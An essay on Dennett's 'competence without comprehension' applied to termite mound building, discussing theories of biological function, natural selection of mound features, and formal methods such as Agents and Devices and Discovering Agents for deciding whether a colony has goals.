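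The best candidate for understanding on a larger scale is how termites responded when Korb and Linsenmair felled the trees shading their mounds. The termites gave the newly sunlit mounds more complex surfaces, and carbon dioxide fell. A human engineer might have done the same on purpose. However, sunlight also changes the temperature and dampness of the surface where the workers build, so they could have responded to those conditions without knowing about carbon dioxide in the nest. To test this, an experimenter would have to make the nest stuffy without changing conditions at the building site, then see whether workers there responded usefully. Even a useful response might not show understanding, since workers could carry traces of the stale air on their bodies or simply become more active.

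A worker can also switch sensibly between tasks without an overall view of them. The 2017 book takes an account of this from David McFarland, a biologist and roboticist, in which an animal has several "myopic" controllers, each triggered by a particular condition, such as hunger or a nearby opportunity. When one condition becomes more pressing than another, its controller interrupts and takes over for a while. Bruinsma's workers, which stopped building when they had nothing to drink, would fit this description. They would not have to weigh the mound's needs against their own thirst in order to stop.

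Some biologists describe the workers in more mental terms. *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour of both human and animal systems?* says a breach in a mound creates a "cognitive disparity" that repair resolves. In this account, still air and steady levels of gas and moisture "appeal" to termites, and a damaged wall lets in unappealing gusts. The paper applies this both to single termites and to the swarm. For a single worker, the description is compatible with Dennett's premise, because a termite could prefer still air, and even have the goal of reaching it, without any idea that a mound keeps the air still.

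So the premise is best supported in a limited form, which is all the argument needs. Workers may understand a little of what they are doing with a pellet, but there is no good evidence that any of them understands the wall, let alone the ventilation.

However, termites may not fit Dennett's phrase exactly. A cuckoo chick that clears a nest has the competence itself and lacks the comprehension, but no single termite is competent to build a mound. Thousands of workers have that competence together, while the evidence about comprehension concerns individual termites. The phrase fits exactly only if the colony doesn't understand the mound either, and whether a colony could have a mind of its own is a separate question.

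### Dennett's rule and Clatterbuck's objection

The evidence shows that workers could build much of what they build without understanding it, but this alone does not establish that they don't understand it. For that further step, Dennett offered a rule in the 2017 book. If understanding is not needed to explain an animal's competence, he wrote, "don't indulge in extravagant anthropomorphism". The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a similar rule in the nineteenth century, that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do.

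In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck questions what justifies such a rule. Clatterbuck points out that even very simple processes can produce sophisticated-looking behaviour in the right conditions. Behaviour alone will therefore rarely settle whether an animal comprehends what it is doing, and the conclusion will depend heavily on the rule. An appeal to simplicity doesn't settle the question either. When a chimpanzee behaves like a person, it may be simplest to suppose that two such close relatives have similar minds. But people differ from chimpanzees in language, tool use, causal reasoning and much else, and one large change in the human line may be a simpler explanation for all of these differences. Choosing between these explanations requires a theory of what kinds of minds there are and how they evolved.

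Dennett's theory sorts creatures into four kinds. Darwinian creatures have fixed, inherited responses. Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error, and Popperian creatures test actions in an internal model before taking them. Gregorian creatures, which for Dennett means humans, also have words and other thinking tools, and can think about their own models.

Clatterbuck's main complaint is that the book does not properly explain how one kind of creature gave rise to the next. If a Popperian creature doesn't understand its internal model and has no inner judge to assess the results, it is unclear what picks out the best one. Dennett also credits words with the great leap in human understanding, but a creature may need to grasp abstract relations before words for them are useful to it. If Popperian animals already had that grasp, then some animals without language understand things, and the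 rule that none do is wrong. If they didn't, it is unclear how words could have begun.

In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) concedes that he "skimped" on the transitions and sketches one. Perhaps the first Popperian creatures ranked their options by immediate feelings of attraction or disgust. A rat that falls ill after eating quickly links the illness with the food's smell, so it can learn from one experience to avoid that danger, though an experimenter can easily fool it. On this sketch, no inner judge is necessary, because a bad option smells bad. Dennett also replies that understanding words is a result of using them, not a precondition. Children begin by using words they barely understand, and he thinks our ancestors did too.

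He also defends the rule as a starting assumption. He says researchers should treat "lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis" because competence without comprehension is found everywhere in life, and comprehension is nearly always optional.

This defence is weaker than it looks. If biologists use the rule to decide which animals lack comprehension, they cannot also cite the number of such animals as a reason to trust it. The reply is also a defence of a milder claim than the book's rule, which was not to credit an animal with any comprehension where competence would be enough. An animal can lack human-level comprehension and still have some, as Dennett's own gradualism suggests. Finally, failing to refute a null hypothesis does not show that it is true.

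The objection is much stronger for chimpanzees than for termites. Termites are cockroaches, so they have no close relative known to understand architecture whose abilities they might share. Their inherited responses to scent or dampness would make them mostly Darwinian creatures. Memory and a sense of direction do not fit neatly into Dennett's four kinds of creature, but he says in his reply that the kinds are "cartoons" of real minds.

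However, the rule applies only where competence can explain what the animal does. So far, the models can explain pillars and tunnels this way, but not a complete *Macrotermes* mound.

### Does the argument need a cement pheromone?

Popular accounts of termite building often rely on the cement pheromone, for which the evidence is now weak. Dennett's argument would also be weakened if it depended on the pheromone.

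The argument does not depend on which local cue the workers follow. In the Oxford talk, Dennett said only that termites respond to local triggers according to their genetic dispositions. If premise 2 had said that a worker adds its pellet where the soil smells of earlier pellets, we could replace the smell with fast evaporation, a curved surface or a crowd of digging nestmates without changing the rest of the argument. A worker can detect each of these where it stands, and none of them represents the whole mound. The same is true of the queen's scent, since a worker can stop where the scent is faint without knowing that it is building a chamber.

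The case for competence without comprehension is slightly clearer if termites are guided by evaporation rather than a cement pheromone. Water evaporates faster from the tip of a pillar because of how vapour diffuses, whether or not termites are present. A pheromone would be a signal from one builder to others, which people could easily imagine carries instructions.

Because researchers still disagree about which cues termites follow, nobody can point to one rule and show that it accounts for what workers do in a real mound. The premise that workers build without an idea of the whole mound therefore rests on several candidate mechanisms, none of which requires such an idea. Overturning it would take a very different sort of discovery. For instance, if workers toured a mound before building and then corrected a chimney that experimenters had moved, even though conditions at the building site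 were unchanged, it would be much harder to deny that they had some idea of the whole.

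## If no termite intends it, what makes ventilation the mound's purpose?

Biologists say the ducts in a termite mound are for ventilation, much as they say the heart is for pumping blood. A duct in a human building gets its purpose from the person who planned or installed it. A mound has no such person, so its ducts must get their purpose, if they have one, in some other way. Philosophers have looked for that purpose both in the history that produced the ducts and in what the ducts do for the colony now.

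### Air, shade and plants

A mound exchanges gas between the nest and the outside air. It also casts shade and feeds nearby plants. Seymour, Korb and colleagues (2023), in *Need for shared internal mound conditions by fungus-growing Macrotermes does not predict*, explain that *Macrotermes* termites change the distribution of water and nutrients in the soil and that their mounds increase plant diversity.

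Gas exchange and shade are both effects of a termite mound, meaning things the mound causes. A function is an effect that the mound is for. A goal is an effect that something aims at, like the temperature set on a thermostat. Termites apparently aim at neither gas exchange nor shade, but most people would still call gas exchange a function of the mound and shade a side effect.

Usefulness alone doesn't explain the difference. Noses are useful for holding up glasses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) points out, but that is not their function. Plants on a mound might drop leaves within easy reach of foraging termites. This would help the colony, but it wouldn't make growing plants the mound's purpose.

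### Functions that come from history

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. On this view, casting shade is not a mound's function, because it doesn't explain why any mound exists. But the definition is too broad. *Functional explanation* gives the example of a pebble that props up a rock in a stream. Without the rock, the current would wash the pebble away, so the pebble is there because it props up the rock, but nobody thinks this is its function.

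Two other philosophers, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, avoided such cases by appealing to natural selection. A trait's selected function is an effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping helped earlier animals survive and pass on the genes for hearts, but the noise did not, so only pumping is a selected function. The pebble has no ancestors, so it has no selected function.

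Mounds don't have offspring either, and no mound is a copy of an earlier one. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) allows for this with the idea of derived functions. Something can have a function because whatever produced it has the function of achieving a certain effect by making such products. Termites inherit ways of responding to cues such as damp air and curved surfaces. If these responses spread because they led to mounds in which colonies could breathe, then ventilation is a function of the responses and, through them, of each mound.

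This account also explains how a mound can fail. In Millikan's example, a defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it can't open one. A mound with waterlogged pores would likewise still be for ventilation. A mound that cast no shade on a cloudy day would not be defective, because casting shade is not its purpose.

A drawback of this account is that a thing's function depends on its history even when that history makes no difference to how the thing works. Millikan imagines scattered molecules coming together by chance to form an exact double of a person. The double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function. Similarly, a landslide could in principle leave a heap identical to a termite mound. The heap would ventilate a colony well, but ventilation would not be its function.

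Many people find this hard to accept. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but has a different chemical makeup. She intends her definition to identify what underlies real cases of purpose, as chemists identified what water is, and she doesn't claim that it matches what people have in mind when they use the word. This also answers the objection that William Harvey knew what hearts were for in the seventeenth century, long before Darwin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander replied that a definition of function should capture the concept that the relevant scientists use.

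### Functions without history

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued instead that functions explain how a larger system does something, not why its parts exist. On an assembly line, a worker's function is whatever the worker does that helps explain how the line makes its product. If the worker also whistles, the whistling isn't part of that function because it doesn't help explain how the product gets made.

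The same kind of explanation applies to a colony's ability to get rid of carbon dioxide. The ducts' function is to move air, and the pores' function is to let gas through the wall, however they came about. The ducts and pores in the heap the landslide left would have the same functions.

On Cummins's account, the function of a part depends on which system one wants to explain. If the question is how a savannah supports so many kinds of plant, then supplying nutrients is a function of termite mounds. Millikan objects that clouds would likewise have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose. Cummins does say that such an explanation is interesting only if the parts do simpler and different things from the whole, and if their organisation explains much of what the whole does. Supplying nutrients could meet these conditions, but casting shade does not,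 since a mound casts a shadow simply because it is large and opaque.

Cummins also thought that accounts based on selection misunderstood evolution. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that pumps out excess water in fresh water. Some marine species have one too, although they have no excess water to remove. Cummins argued that an organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and that mutations change genes regardless of the effects. Selection can eliminate bad genetic plans but cannot produce good ones. By the same reasoning, a termite drops its pellet where it does because of the genes it inherited, not because ventilation is useful.

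This is right about where each mutation comes from, but it leaves out the effect of selection over many generations. Suppose good ventilation requires ten small changes in how workers build, and each helps a little. Once the first has spread, the second is far more likely to arise in a colony that already has it. Selection can therefore spread a combination that mutation alone would almost never produce. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* also argues, against Cummins, that what an evolved structure does can help explain why it is present.

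The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that both kinds of function are real and important, and that they need not be merged. This seems right for the mound. How a colony gets its air is a question about functions in Cummins's sense, and the measurements of airflow in India and Namibia provide much of the answer. Why mounds have ducts is a question about selected functions, which no measurement of airflow can settle on its own.

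### Reasons that nobody had

Dennett's free-floating rationales are closely related to selected functions. If selection favoured building the ducts because a large colony needs fresh air, that need would be the ducts' rationale.

One objection is that talk of the mound's purpose is only a manner of speaking. Reasons belong to someone, and all that happened is that some colonies reproduced more than others. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed a related objection, that selection has no mind and so cannot favour a trait under one description and not another. For example, a more porous wall may let more gas through and also drain faster after rain. If the two effects always occur together, it is unclear what could make ventilation, rather than drainage, the reason for the pores.

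Fodor's problem can be answered, at least in principle, by asking whether porous walls would still have spread if they had drained faster but let no more gas through. This question is about causes, so it has an answer without any mind having to choose between the descriptions, though the answer may be very hard to find. Both effects may have mattered.

Dennett answers the broader objection in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* by arguing that free-floating rationales are no more mysterious than numbers or centres of gravity. Cubes had eight corners before anyone could count them, and asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists. A centre of gravity helps us predict when an object will topple, even though it isn't an extra piece of matter inside the object. A rationale can also help us make predictions. If ducts are for ventilation, they should be more elaborate in colonies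 that need more air, which we would not expect from a bare list of which colonies lived and died.

This is a good reply as long as the rationale refers to a real history of selection. It doesn't make the reason a cause in addition to the successes and failures of past colonies, and Dennett doesn't need it to be one. But if no such selection took place, the supposed rationale is false.

### Selecting a structure that no worker builds alone

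Selection can act on a mound even though each worker builds only a tiny part of it and normally leaves no offspring. The workers share parents with the colony's winged young, which can carry the same genes when they leave to found new colonies. Suppose the queen carries a genetic variant that makes her workers build slightly more porous walls. If the colony then raises more winged young, some of them will take the variant to new colonies.

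The British biologist Richard Dawkins described this kind of case in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype usually means its body and behaviour, as shaped by its genes and surroundings. Dawkins argued that there was no good reason to exclude effects outside the body. A beaver's genes affect its dam as well as its teeth, and a gene can spread because of its effect on the dam. An effect counts as part of the phenotype only if it influences the success of the genes that produce it, so a mound's shade would not count if it made no difference to the colony. The idea is now familiar in termite research, and *Termite-engineered microbial communities of termite nest structures* extends it to the microbes in the nest.

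One can also describe the process as selection among colonies, where colonies with better mounds leave more daughter colonies. When a colony is a single family, this description and Dawkins's are largely two ways of explaining the same events.

Even a small reproductive advantage can make a rare variant common. Suppose that 1% of colonies carry the variant for porous walls and that each leaves 1% more daughter colonies than the others. After 500 generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers will have grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and carriers will make up roughly 59% of all colonies. The variant spreads without anything comparing a mound with an ideal mound. This calculation assumes that daughter colonies always inherit the variant, and it ignores luck, which often eliminates rare variants.

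Seymour and colleagues report that termites repeatedly abandon and recolonise mounds, some of which are more than 2,000 years old. A colony that moves into an old mound benefits from the work of termites that may not be closely related to it, so its success partly reflects other colonies' genes.

The fungus may also affect the mound. Vesala and colleagues compared 164 mounds in Kenya and found that colonies of *Macrotermes subhyalinus* growing one particular fungus usually had small mounds, which in this species stay warmer than large ones. The researchers suggest that the termites may adjust their building to what the fungus needs. But a young colony is thought to pick up its fungus from its surroundings, so it may grow a different fungus from its parents' and build a different mound. Selection could not accumulate such differences, though it could favour the ability to adjust.

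Even if selection favoured ventilation, that would give the mound a function without giving anything a goal. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists may treat an evolved thing as an agent with a goal only if its traits serve one common end. An animal's eyes, legs and gut usually meet this condition because they all contribute to its survival and reproduction. If its parts had evolved to serve conflicting ends, biologists would have no single goal to attribute to the animal.

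Okasha's condition allows compromises. The forest mounds of *Macrotermes bellicosus* trade some gas exchange for warmth, but both help the colony to reproduce. Workers would violate the condition if they built in a way that favoured their own eggs over the queen's. Meeting the condition doesn't show that the system represents a goal, since traits can serve a common end without any part of the system encoding it.

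### Selection in place of a designer

It is tempting to argue that because no designer had the goal of ventilating the nest, nothing shaped the mound towards ventilation. The premise is well supported, but the conclusion does not follow. If earlier colonies with better ventilation left more descendants, then termites build as they do today partly because of what that way of building did for colonies in the past. Selection then takes the designer's place in explaining why the structure suits the colony's needs. (Training can do something similar for an AI system.)

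A designer can plan for conditions that have never occurred, whereas selection depends on what has already happened. If the climate changed, termites would keep responding in the ways they inherited, even if the resulting mounds no longer suited them. Their responses are flexible, but past selection produced that flexibility too.

The usefulness of ventilation does not show that selection favoured it. Some ventilation may be a by-product of piling up pellets, since any such pile has gaps, and air circulated even in an abandoned mound. To show that selection improved ventilation, researchers would need to know how well an ordinary heap of soil ventilates.

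A trait can also acquire a use long after it first appears, which Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba called exaptation. Feathers may have spread because they helped in courtship or kept animals warm, and only later become useful for flight. Similarly, the first mounds could have been defences, or simply soil left over from digging. Selection might still have favoured features that termites added later because they ventilated the mound, or kept mounds partly because they provide ventilation. Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory ties a trait's function to recent selection, so under it ventilation could still be a function of mounds, whatever the first ones were for.

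### Was ventilation selected for?

The best evidence would come from colonies of one species in one habitat. Researchers would need to find inherited differences in how the colonies build, show that these differences affect gas exchange, and count how many successful daughter colonies each colony produces. They would also need to separate the effects of gas exchange from those of warmth, humidity and defence, since a change to the wall can alter all four.

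Existing comparisons supply only parts of this. Korb and Linsenmair (1998), in *The effects of temperature on the architecture and distribution of Macrotermes bellicosus*, measured a mound's complexity by dividing its surface area by that of a smooth cone of the same height and width. The savannah mounds were more complex than the forest ones and much denser, with up to 22.7 live mounds per hectare against 6.5. Korb adds that forest colonies have lower lifetime reproductive success. Reproductive success is the right measure, but a comparison between habitats doesn't show that colonies with better-ventilated mounds reproduce more within either habitat.

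The tree-felling experiment shows that the difference in shape isn't simply genetic, because the same colonies built differently once they had more sun. Selection may have favoured this flexibility, but the experiment cannot show that it did, or that gas exchange was the reason.

The changes in mounds as colonies grow are more suggestive. According to Korb, small colonies build thick-walled domes in both savannah and forest. In the savannah, the walls become thinner and ridges appear as the colony grows and needs more air, as expected if ridges are for gas exchange. Korb argued that forest mounds lack ridges not only because ridges would drive little air in the shade. Elsewhere in Ivory Coast the same species builds several large turrets, which would have given the forest mounds more surface for gas exchange. The forest termites instead put thick layers of soil around the nest, so keeping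 warm probably matters too.

Comparisons between species could show whether ventilation features evolved repeatedly in similar circumstances. Closely related species may share a feature because their common ancestor had it, so separate origins are more informative. Mizumoto and Bourguignon report that mound-building evolved independently at least six times in one group of Australian termites. This suggests that mounds are useful, but it doesn't show what for. Oberst and colleagues link the variety of mound shapes to keeping out predators as well as to climate inside the nest. *The diversity of social complexity in termites* uses a family tree of 637 species. With a tree like this and enough data on mounds, researchers could test whether ducts tend to evolve after colonies become larger.

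The evidence from climate is mixed. Vesala and colleagues found that open mounds in Kenya were cooler inside than closed ones nearby, and suggested that large open shafts might be an adaptation to hot lowlands. But they note that some *Odontotermes* species build open mounds in cool, shady forests. Seymour and colleagues modelled the ranges of six African *Macrotermes* species, which need similar conditions inside their nests. Minimum temperature had by far the most influence on the range of *M. bellicosus*, while for *M. natalensis* the amount and seasonality of rainfall accounted for about half of the influence. Differences in mounds might help explain this, but the researchers say each species' mound size and architecture still need to be mapped against climate. Korb argues in *Termite Mound Architecture, from Function to Construction* that mounds are adapted to local conditions but that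 no single factor explains their shape.

Whether this is enough depends on how strictly one defines a selected function. Buller distinguishes a strong definition, which requires selection for the trait, from weaker ones that do not mention selection for it. On a weaker definition, it may be enough that ventilation helped past colonies survive and pass on their ways of building. It very likely did, since a large colony would suffocate in a sealed mound. The strong definition requires that colonies with better-ventilated mounds outcompeted colonies with worse-ventilated ones. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it directly for any particular duct, ridge or pore.

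Korb suggests another comparison, at the hot, dry edge of the termites' range. With strong ventilation, a colony there would lose water that it could not easily replace, so mounds should allow less gas exchange in order to stay damp.

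## Does the colony as a whole have goals, and how could one tell?

Natural selection can make ventilation a function of the mound even if neither the termites nor the colony aims at it. But people have plans even though none of their neurons does, so a colony of two million termites might also have goals, even though no worker understands the mound. Some biologists think colonies do have goals, and their best evidence is how termites respond to damage to the mound.

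### The case for a colony that knows its mound

Biologists use the term "swarm cognition" to mean roughly that an insect swarm can appear to think because of how the insects interact with each other and their surroundings (Trianni, Tuci and colleagues, 2011). J. Scott Turner, who proposed the wind theory of ventilation, applies this idea to *Macrotermes*. In a description of a 2007 talk, quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Swarm cognition* (2009), he says that the termites and their mound form a cognitive system that "has knowledge of its world" and can turn this knowledge into a working structure.

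Turner also treats the mound as part of an extended organism, one whose physiology continues outside the bodies of its members, with the mound acting as something like a lung. He thinks the mound also serves as a map, because its passages affect how moving air, moisture and disturbances reach the workers. This lets the swarm detect the structure's condition and where it needs repair.

Turner's main argument is that a colony regulates itself, like a room with a thermostat. He accepts that the temperature of the nest isn't regulated and stays steady only as a deep cellar's does. But he thinks the termites regulate the air in the nest, because oxygen levels were about the same in mounds of three size classes, although the colonies in the larger mounds use more oxygen. He also reports that when termites start an extra fungus garden beside the main nest, they always build a small additional mound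 with it.

Turner doesn't think self-organised building is enough to explain the *Macrotermes* mound, because many termites build by stigmergy but only a few genera produce anything like it. He thinks regulation is also needed. A dense mass of fungus keeps altering the air in the nest, and the termites keep working to restore it.

The genera also differ in colony size and perhaps in how individual workers respond to stale or dry air, which weakens this comparison. If workers rework the soil wherever the air bothers them, a dense mass of fungus will cause them to rework more soil without any regulator above the workers. The steady oxygen levels may also have a simple explanation. A larger colony has more workers to carry soil, so it builds a larger mound, which can exchange more gas. Oxygen could then stay level without anything in the colony responding to it. Nest air is also not always steady,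 since carbon dioxide in the Indian mounds rose and fell daily.

In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), the biologist Michael Levin and Dennett argue more generally that systems other than people can have goals. They complain that biologists readily say cells have functions but say they have goals only as a metaphor for students. They compare this caution to behaviourism, which kept psychologists from explaining people's actions by their hopes and plans. Since the 1940s, they add, engineers have had a practical science of machines that pursue goals and have nothing mysterious inside. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), they call it "simplistic essentialism" to think that only people truly have goals and that other things have them only figuratively. They would replace this division with a scale of how much agency a system has.

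Having a goal doesn't require understanding it, as a thermostat shows, so Dennett could consistently co-write this essay and use termites as an example of competence without comprehension. The essay's subtitle even refers to agents whose agendas may be "unthinking ones". A colony could therefore aim at damp, steady air even if neither the workers nor the colony understood why such air was useful. The essay argues that we should be willing to look for goals, but it doesn't establish where on the scale a termite colony belongs, and it is mainly about cells, tissues and organisms.

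### How termites repair a mound

If someone drills a hole in the side of a mound, a few termites turn up after about ten minutes and start building a mud wall. More and more follow, Turner writes in The Conversation, until workers are sealing the hole in a frenzy. He finds it remarkable that blind insects living a long walk away come to the right place at all. According to National Geographic's *Termite mound in Namibia*, the commotion attracts more termites carrying dirt, and they patch the hole within an hour or so.

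Turner has described in more detail what happens inside. Gusts of wind enter through the hole and disturb the air in the nest, and within minutes workers begin to move up from the nest. They start building in many parts of the mound at once. They work most intensely near the hole, where the air fluctuates most, and fill the gap with a spongy mass of pillars and sheets. Over the following weeks, workers smooth this structure by taking down abrupt edges and carrying the soil outwards to the surface of the mound.

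The most striking repair came after Turner used a front-end loader to scrape away an entire mound, leaving the underground nest intact. Within 90 days the termites had rebuilt the mound to its former shape, including a spire that leaned towards the sun's average midday position. A typical worker lives about six weeks, so few workers from the old mound can have survived until the new one was finished. If there was a memory of the shape, no individual worker held it.

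Animal bodies do something similar when they regrow a lost part. *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?* uses "target morphology" for the shape that stops further growth and remodelling once a body reaches it. A body can reach this shape from different starting points. By this definition, a mound could have a target too, if termites rebuild it to much the same shape and then stop.

But the definition covers only behavior, so a system can meet it without storing the shape. Dry sand poured onto a table forms a cone. If someone scoops away one side and pours on more sand, the cone returns with the same slope, because grains slide wherever the slope is too steep to hold them. Nothing in the sand describes a cone. A colony that rebuilds its mound might have a stored target, or it might rebuild without one, as the sand does.

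### Repair without a target

On the deflationary account, workers repair a damaged mound by responding in their usual way to the conditions the damage creates. A hole lets in dry, moving air. Workers that encounter it deposit soil until the air inside is still and damp again, which removes the stimulus to build there. Nothing in this process compares the mound with how it should be.

The return of the old shape after 90 days can also be explained this way. The loader removed the mound but not the nest, which kept giving off the same heat, moisture and odours from the same place. The sun followed the same path, and new workers hatched with the same inherited responses. Similar workers under similar conditions would build a similar mound with a similar lean.

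One detail of Turner's own description favours this account. Workers start building deep inside the mound, where there is nothing to mend, and later dismantle much of what they built. This would be wasted effort if the colony knew where the hole was, but it makes sense if workers build wherever gusts disturb the air, since the gusts travel well beyond the hole.

Turner has also found that manipulating the structure or the conditions in it can push a swarm into odd and useless activity, and he calls these episodes disorders of swarm cognition. These episodes don't refute his view, because optical illusions fool people who can see perfectly well. But errors help show what a system responds to. If termites build in response to a misleading cue, and keep building when it does the colony no good, then the cue explains their behavior better than the benefit that building normally brings.

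Vibrations through the mound probably also alert termites to a breach. Oberst and colleagues say that vibration is increasingly recognised as the main way termites communicate, and suggest that it could be essential for building. This would help explain how workers in the nest learn of a distant hole. But it would not give the colony a target, because an alarm signal does not contain a plan of the mound.

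The deflationary account also has a large gap. Nobody has shown that the responses measured in workers would rebuild a whole *Macrotermes* mound, including the spire. The observed repairs are therefore compatible with both a colony that pursues a goal and workers that follow cues. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to decide between such descriptions.

### Does talk of goals predict better?

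Dennett's own method is the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals and acted rationally on them. The stance is worth taking if it predicts that behavior better, or with less effort, than a description of the system's mechanism does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" is no simpler than "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating", and both predict the same thing. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of the network that chooses its moves would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers,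 whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

To take the intentional stance towards a colony, one has to say what its goal is. From "the colony wants its air still and damp", someone who knew nothing about termites could predict that they will plug a hole and rebuild a mound that a loader has removed. "The colony wants fresh air" is a poor candidate, because termites seal holes that let fresh air in.

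The rule "build where dry or moving air disturbs you" is about as short as the goal attributed to the colony, and it predicts equally well that termites will seal the hole. It also predicts the useless building deep in the mound, which the goal does not, so the rule is more useful for predicting what happens in the hours after a breach. Over months, describing the colony as having goals is more convenient, because nobody can yet calculate from the rule what the finished mound will look like. That advantage depends partly on people's ability to calculate, and it would shrink if the models improved.

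### Weighing a goal against a rule

Orseau and his co-authors turned the comparison into arithmetic. They call a system a device if one describes it by a rule that converts its inputs into actions, and an agent if one describes it by a goal that its actions serve. Every physical system can be described either way, so they ask how probable each kind of description is, given what the system has done. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

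P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The observed behaviour favours the description that made it more probable over the other. A description vague enough to fit almost any behaviour does poorly, because its probability is spread across all the possible outcomes.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a computer grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The program compared four goals, one for each balloon, with a large number of rules that depended only on what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. It allowed for occasional errors under both descriptions. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. The odds still favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one,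 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away.

In another trial the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The researchers found that a simple rule about turning explained its path much better than a goal did, although the program had tested only reaching balloons as a goal, not avoiding walls. The method can compare only the descriptions it is given. For the same reason, when the triangle moved at random, the program gave a 92% probability that it was a device, even though neither description explained the movements well.

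### An experiment that separates the cue from the benefit

We can apply the same arithmetic to termites if we have an experiment in which a goal and a rule predict different results. The following experiment and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an experimenter keeps a colony in a nest with stale air and gives the workers soil pellets and two places to put them. At site A, wet clay dries quickly, which seems to encourage termites to build, but soil put there doesn't affect the air in the nest. At site B, the clay dries slowly, but a heap of soil would deflect fresh air into the nest. The two sites are equally far from the pellets, and the experimenter swaps them between trials in case the termites prefer one side of the chamber.

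If the workers follow the cue, each pellet has a probability of 0.9 of landing at A and 0.1 of landing at B. If the colony is pursuing ventilation, the probabilities are the other way round. Now suppose that nine of ten pellets land at A. For any particular order of pellets, the two probabilities are

Cue rule: 0.9⁹ × 0.1

Ventilation goal: 0.1⁹ × 0.9

Dividing the first by the second gives 9⁹/9 = 9⁸ = 43,046,721, so the result favours the cue rule by about 43 million to one. Someone who began by thinking the goal a thousand times more likely than the rule would end up thinking the rule about 43,000 times more likely.

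This figure is so large because the invented probabilities are far apart and the calculation treats each pellet as independent evidence. If each description had given its favoured site a probability of only 0.6, the same ten pellets would favour the cue rule by about 26 to one. Termites also respond to one another's work, so the first pellet at A might attract the other eight. The ten pellets would then carry little more information than one or two, and a single pellet at A favours the cue rule by only nine to one. It would be safer to use ten separate colonies and record where each did most of its building.

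A defender of colony goals could also reply that the colony wanted fresh air but had no way to learn that site B would supply it, just as a person who presses the wrong light switch in an unfamiliar room still wants light. To test this, the experimenter would have to let the colony experience the effects of each site, perhaps over weeks, and see whether construction shifted to B.

Watching an undisturbed mound, for however long, could not replace such an experiment. In a healthy mound, workers' cues generally lead them to build where building helps the colony, or the colony would not have survived. If a pellet is placed at a site with probability 0.9 whether the workers are following the rule or the colony is pursuing the goal, seeing one there multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 0.9/0.9, which is one. Even a million such pellets would leave the odds unchanged.

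Watching termites repair a mound gives only weak evidence about whether the colony has goals. The air is most disturbed at the edge of a fresh hole, which is also where new soil helps most, so a wall across the hole could mean that the colony aims to mend it or only that termites build where the air is disturbed. Building deep inside the mound is better evidence, because the air is disturbed there but new soil doesn't help close the hole. It counts against the goal of mending the hole, but it was not a controlled test, and the extra walls might calm the air in ways that nobody has measured.

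### Changing what building does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method in *Agents and Devices* could misclassify the rock because it is based only on what a system actually does.

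Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), compared with 30% if it heads left. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice the change. A mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left, while one that heads right out of habit will not.

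We can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would do best to head away from the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. It would still adjust to changes in where the cheese was, as long as its choices affected whether it got any.

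Kenton and colleagues present this as a procedure that can, in principle, discover agents from experiments. Its results can depend on which variables the experimenter chooses and how finely they divide up the system. It also assumes that separate agents have separate goals. When the researchers applied it to a human and a robot that shared one goal, it identified them as a single agent. For the same reason, it could not distinguish workers that all worked towards damp air from a single colony that did, so it could not show whether the goal belonged to the colony or to its members.

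A standard for attributing goals can also be so loose that almost any system meets it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as the beliefs of something solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with incomplete information. On this approach, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as taking actions, though those actions exist only in the interpretation. To apply it to termites, one would first have to specify the colony's internal states, which might include the workers' nervous systems, the scents in the tunnels and perhaps the shape of the mound.

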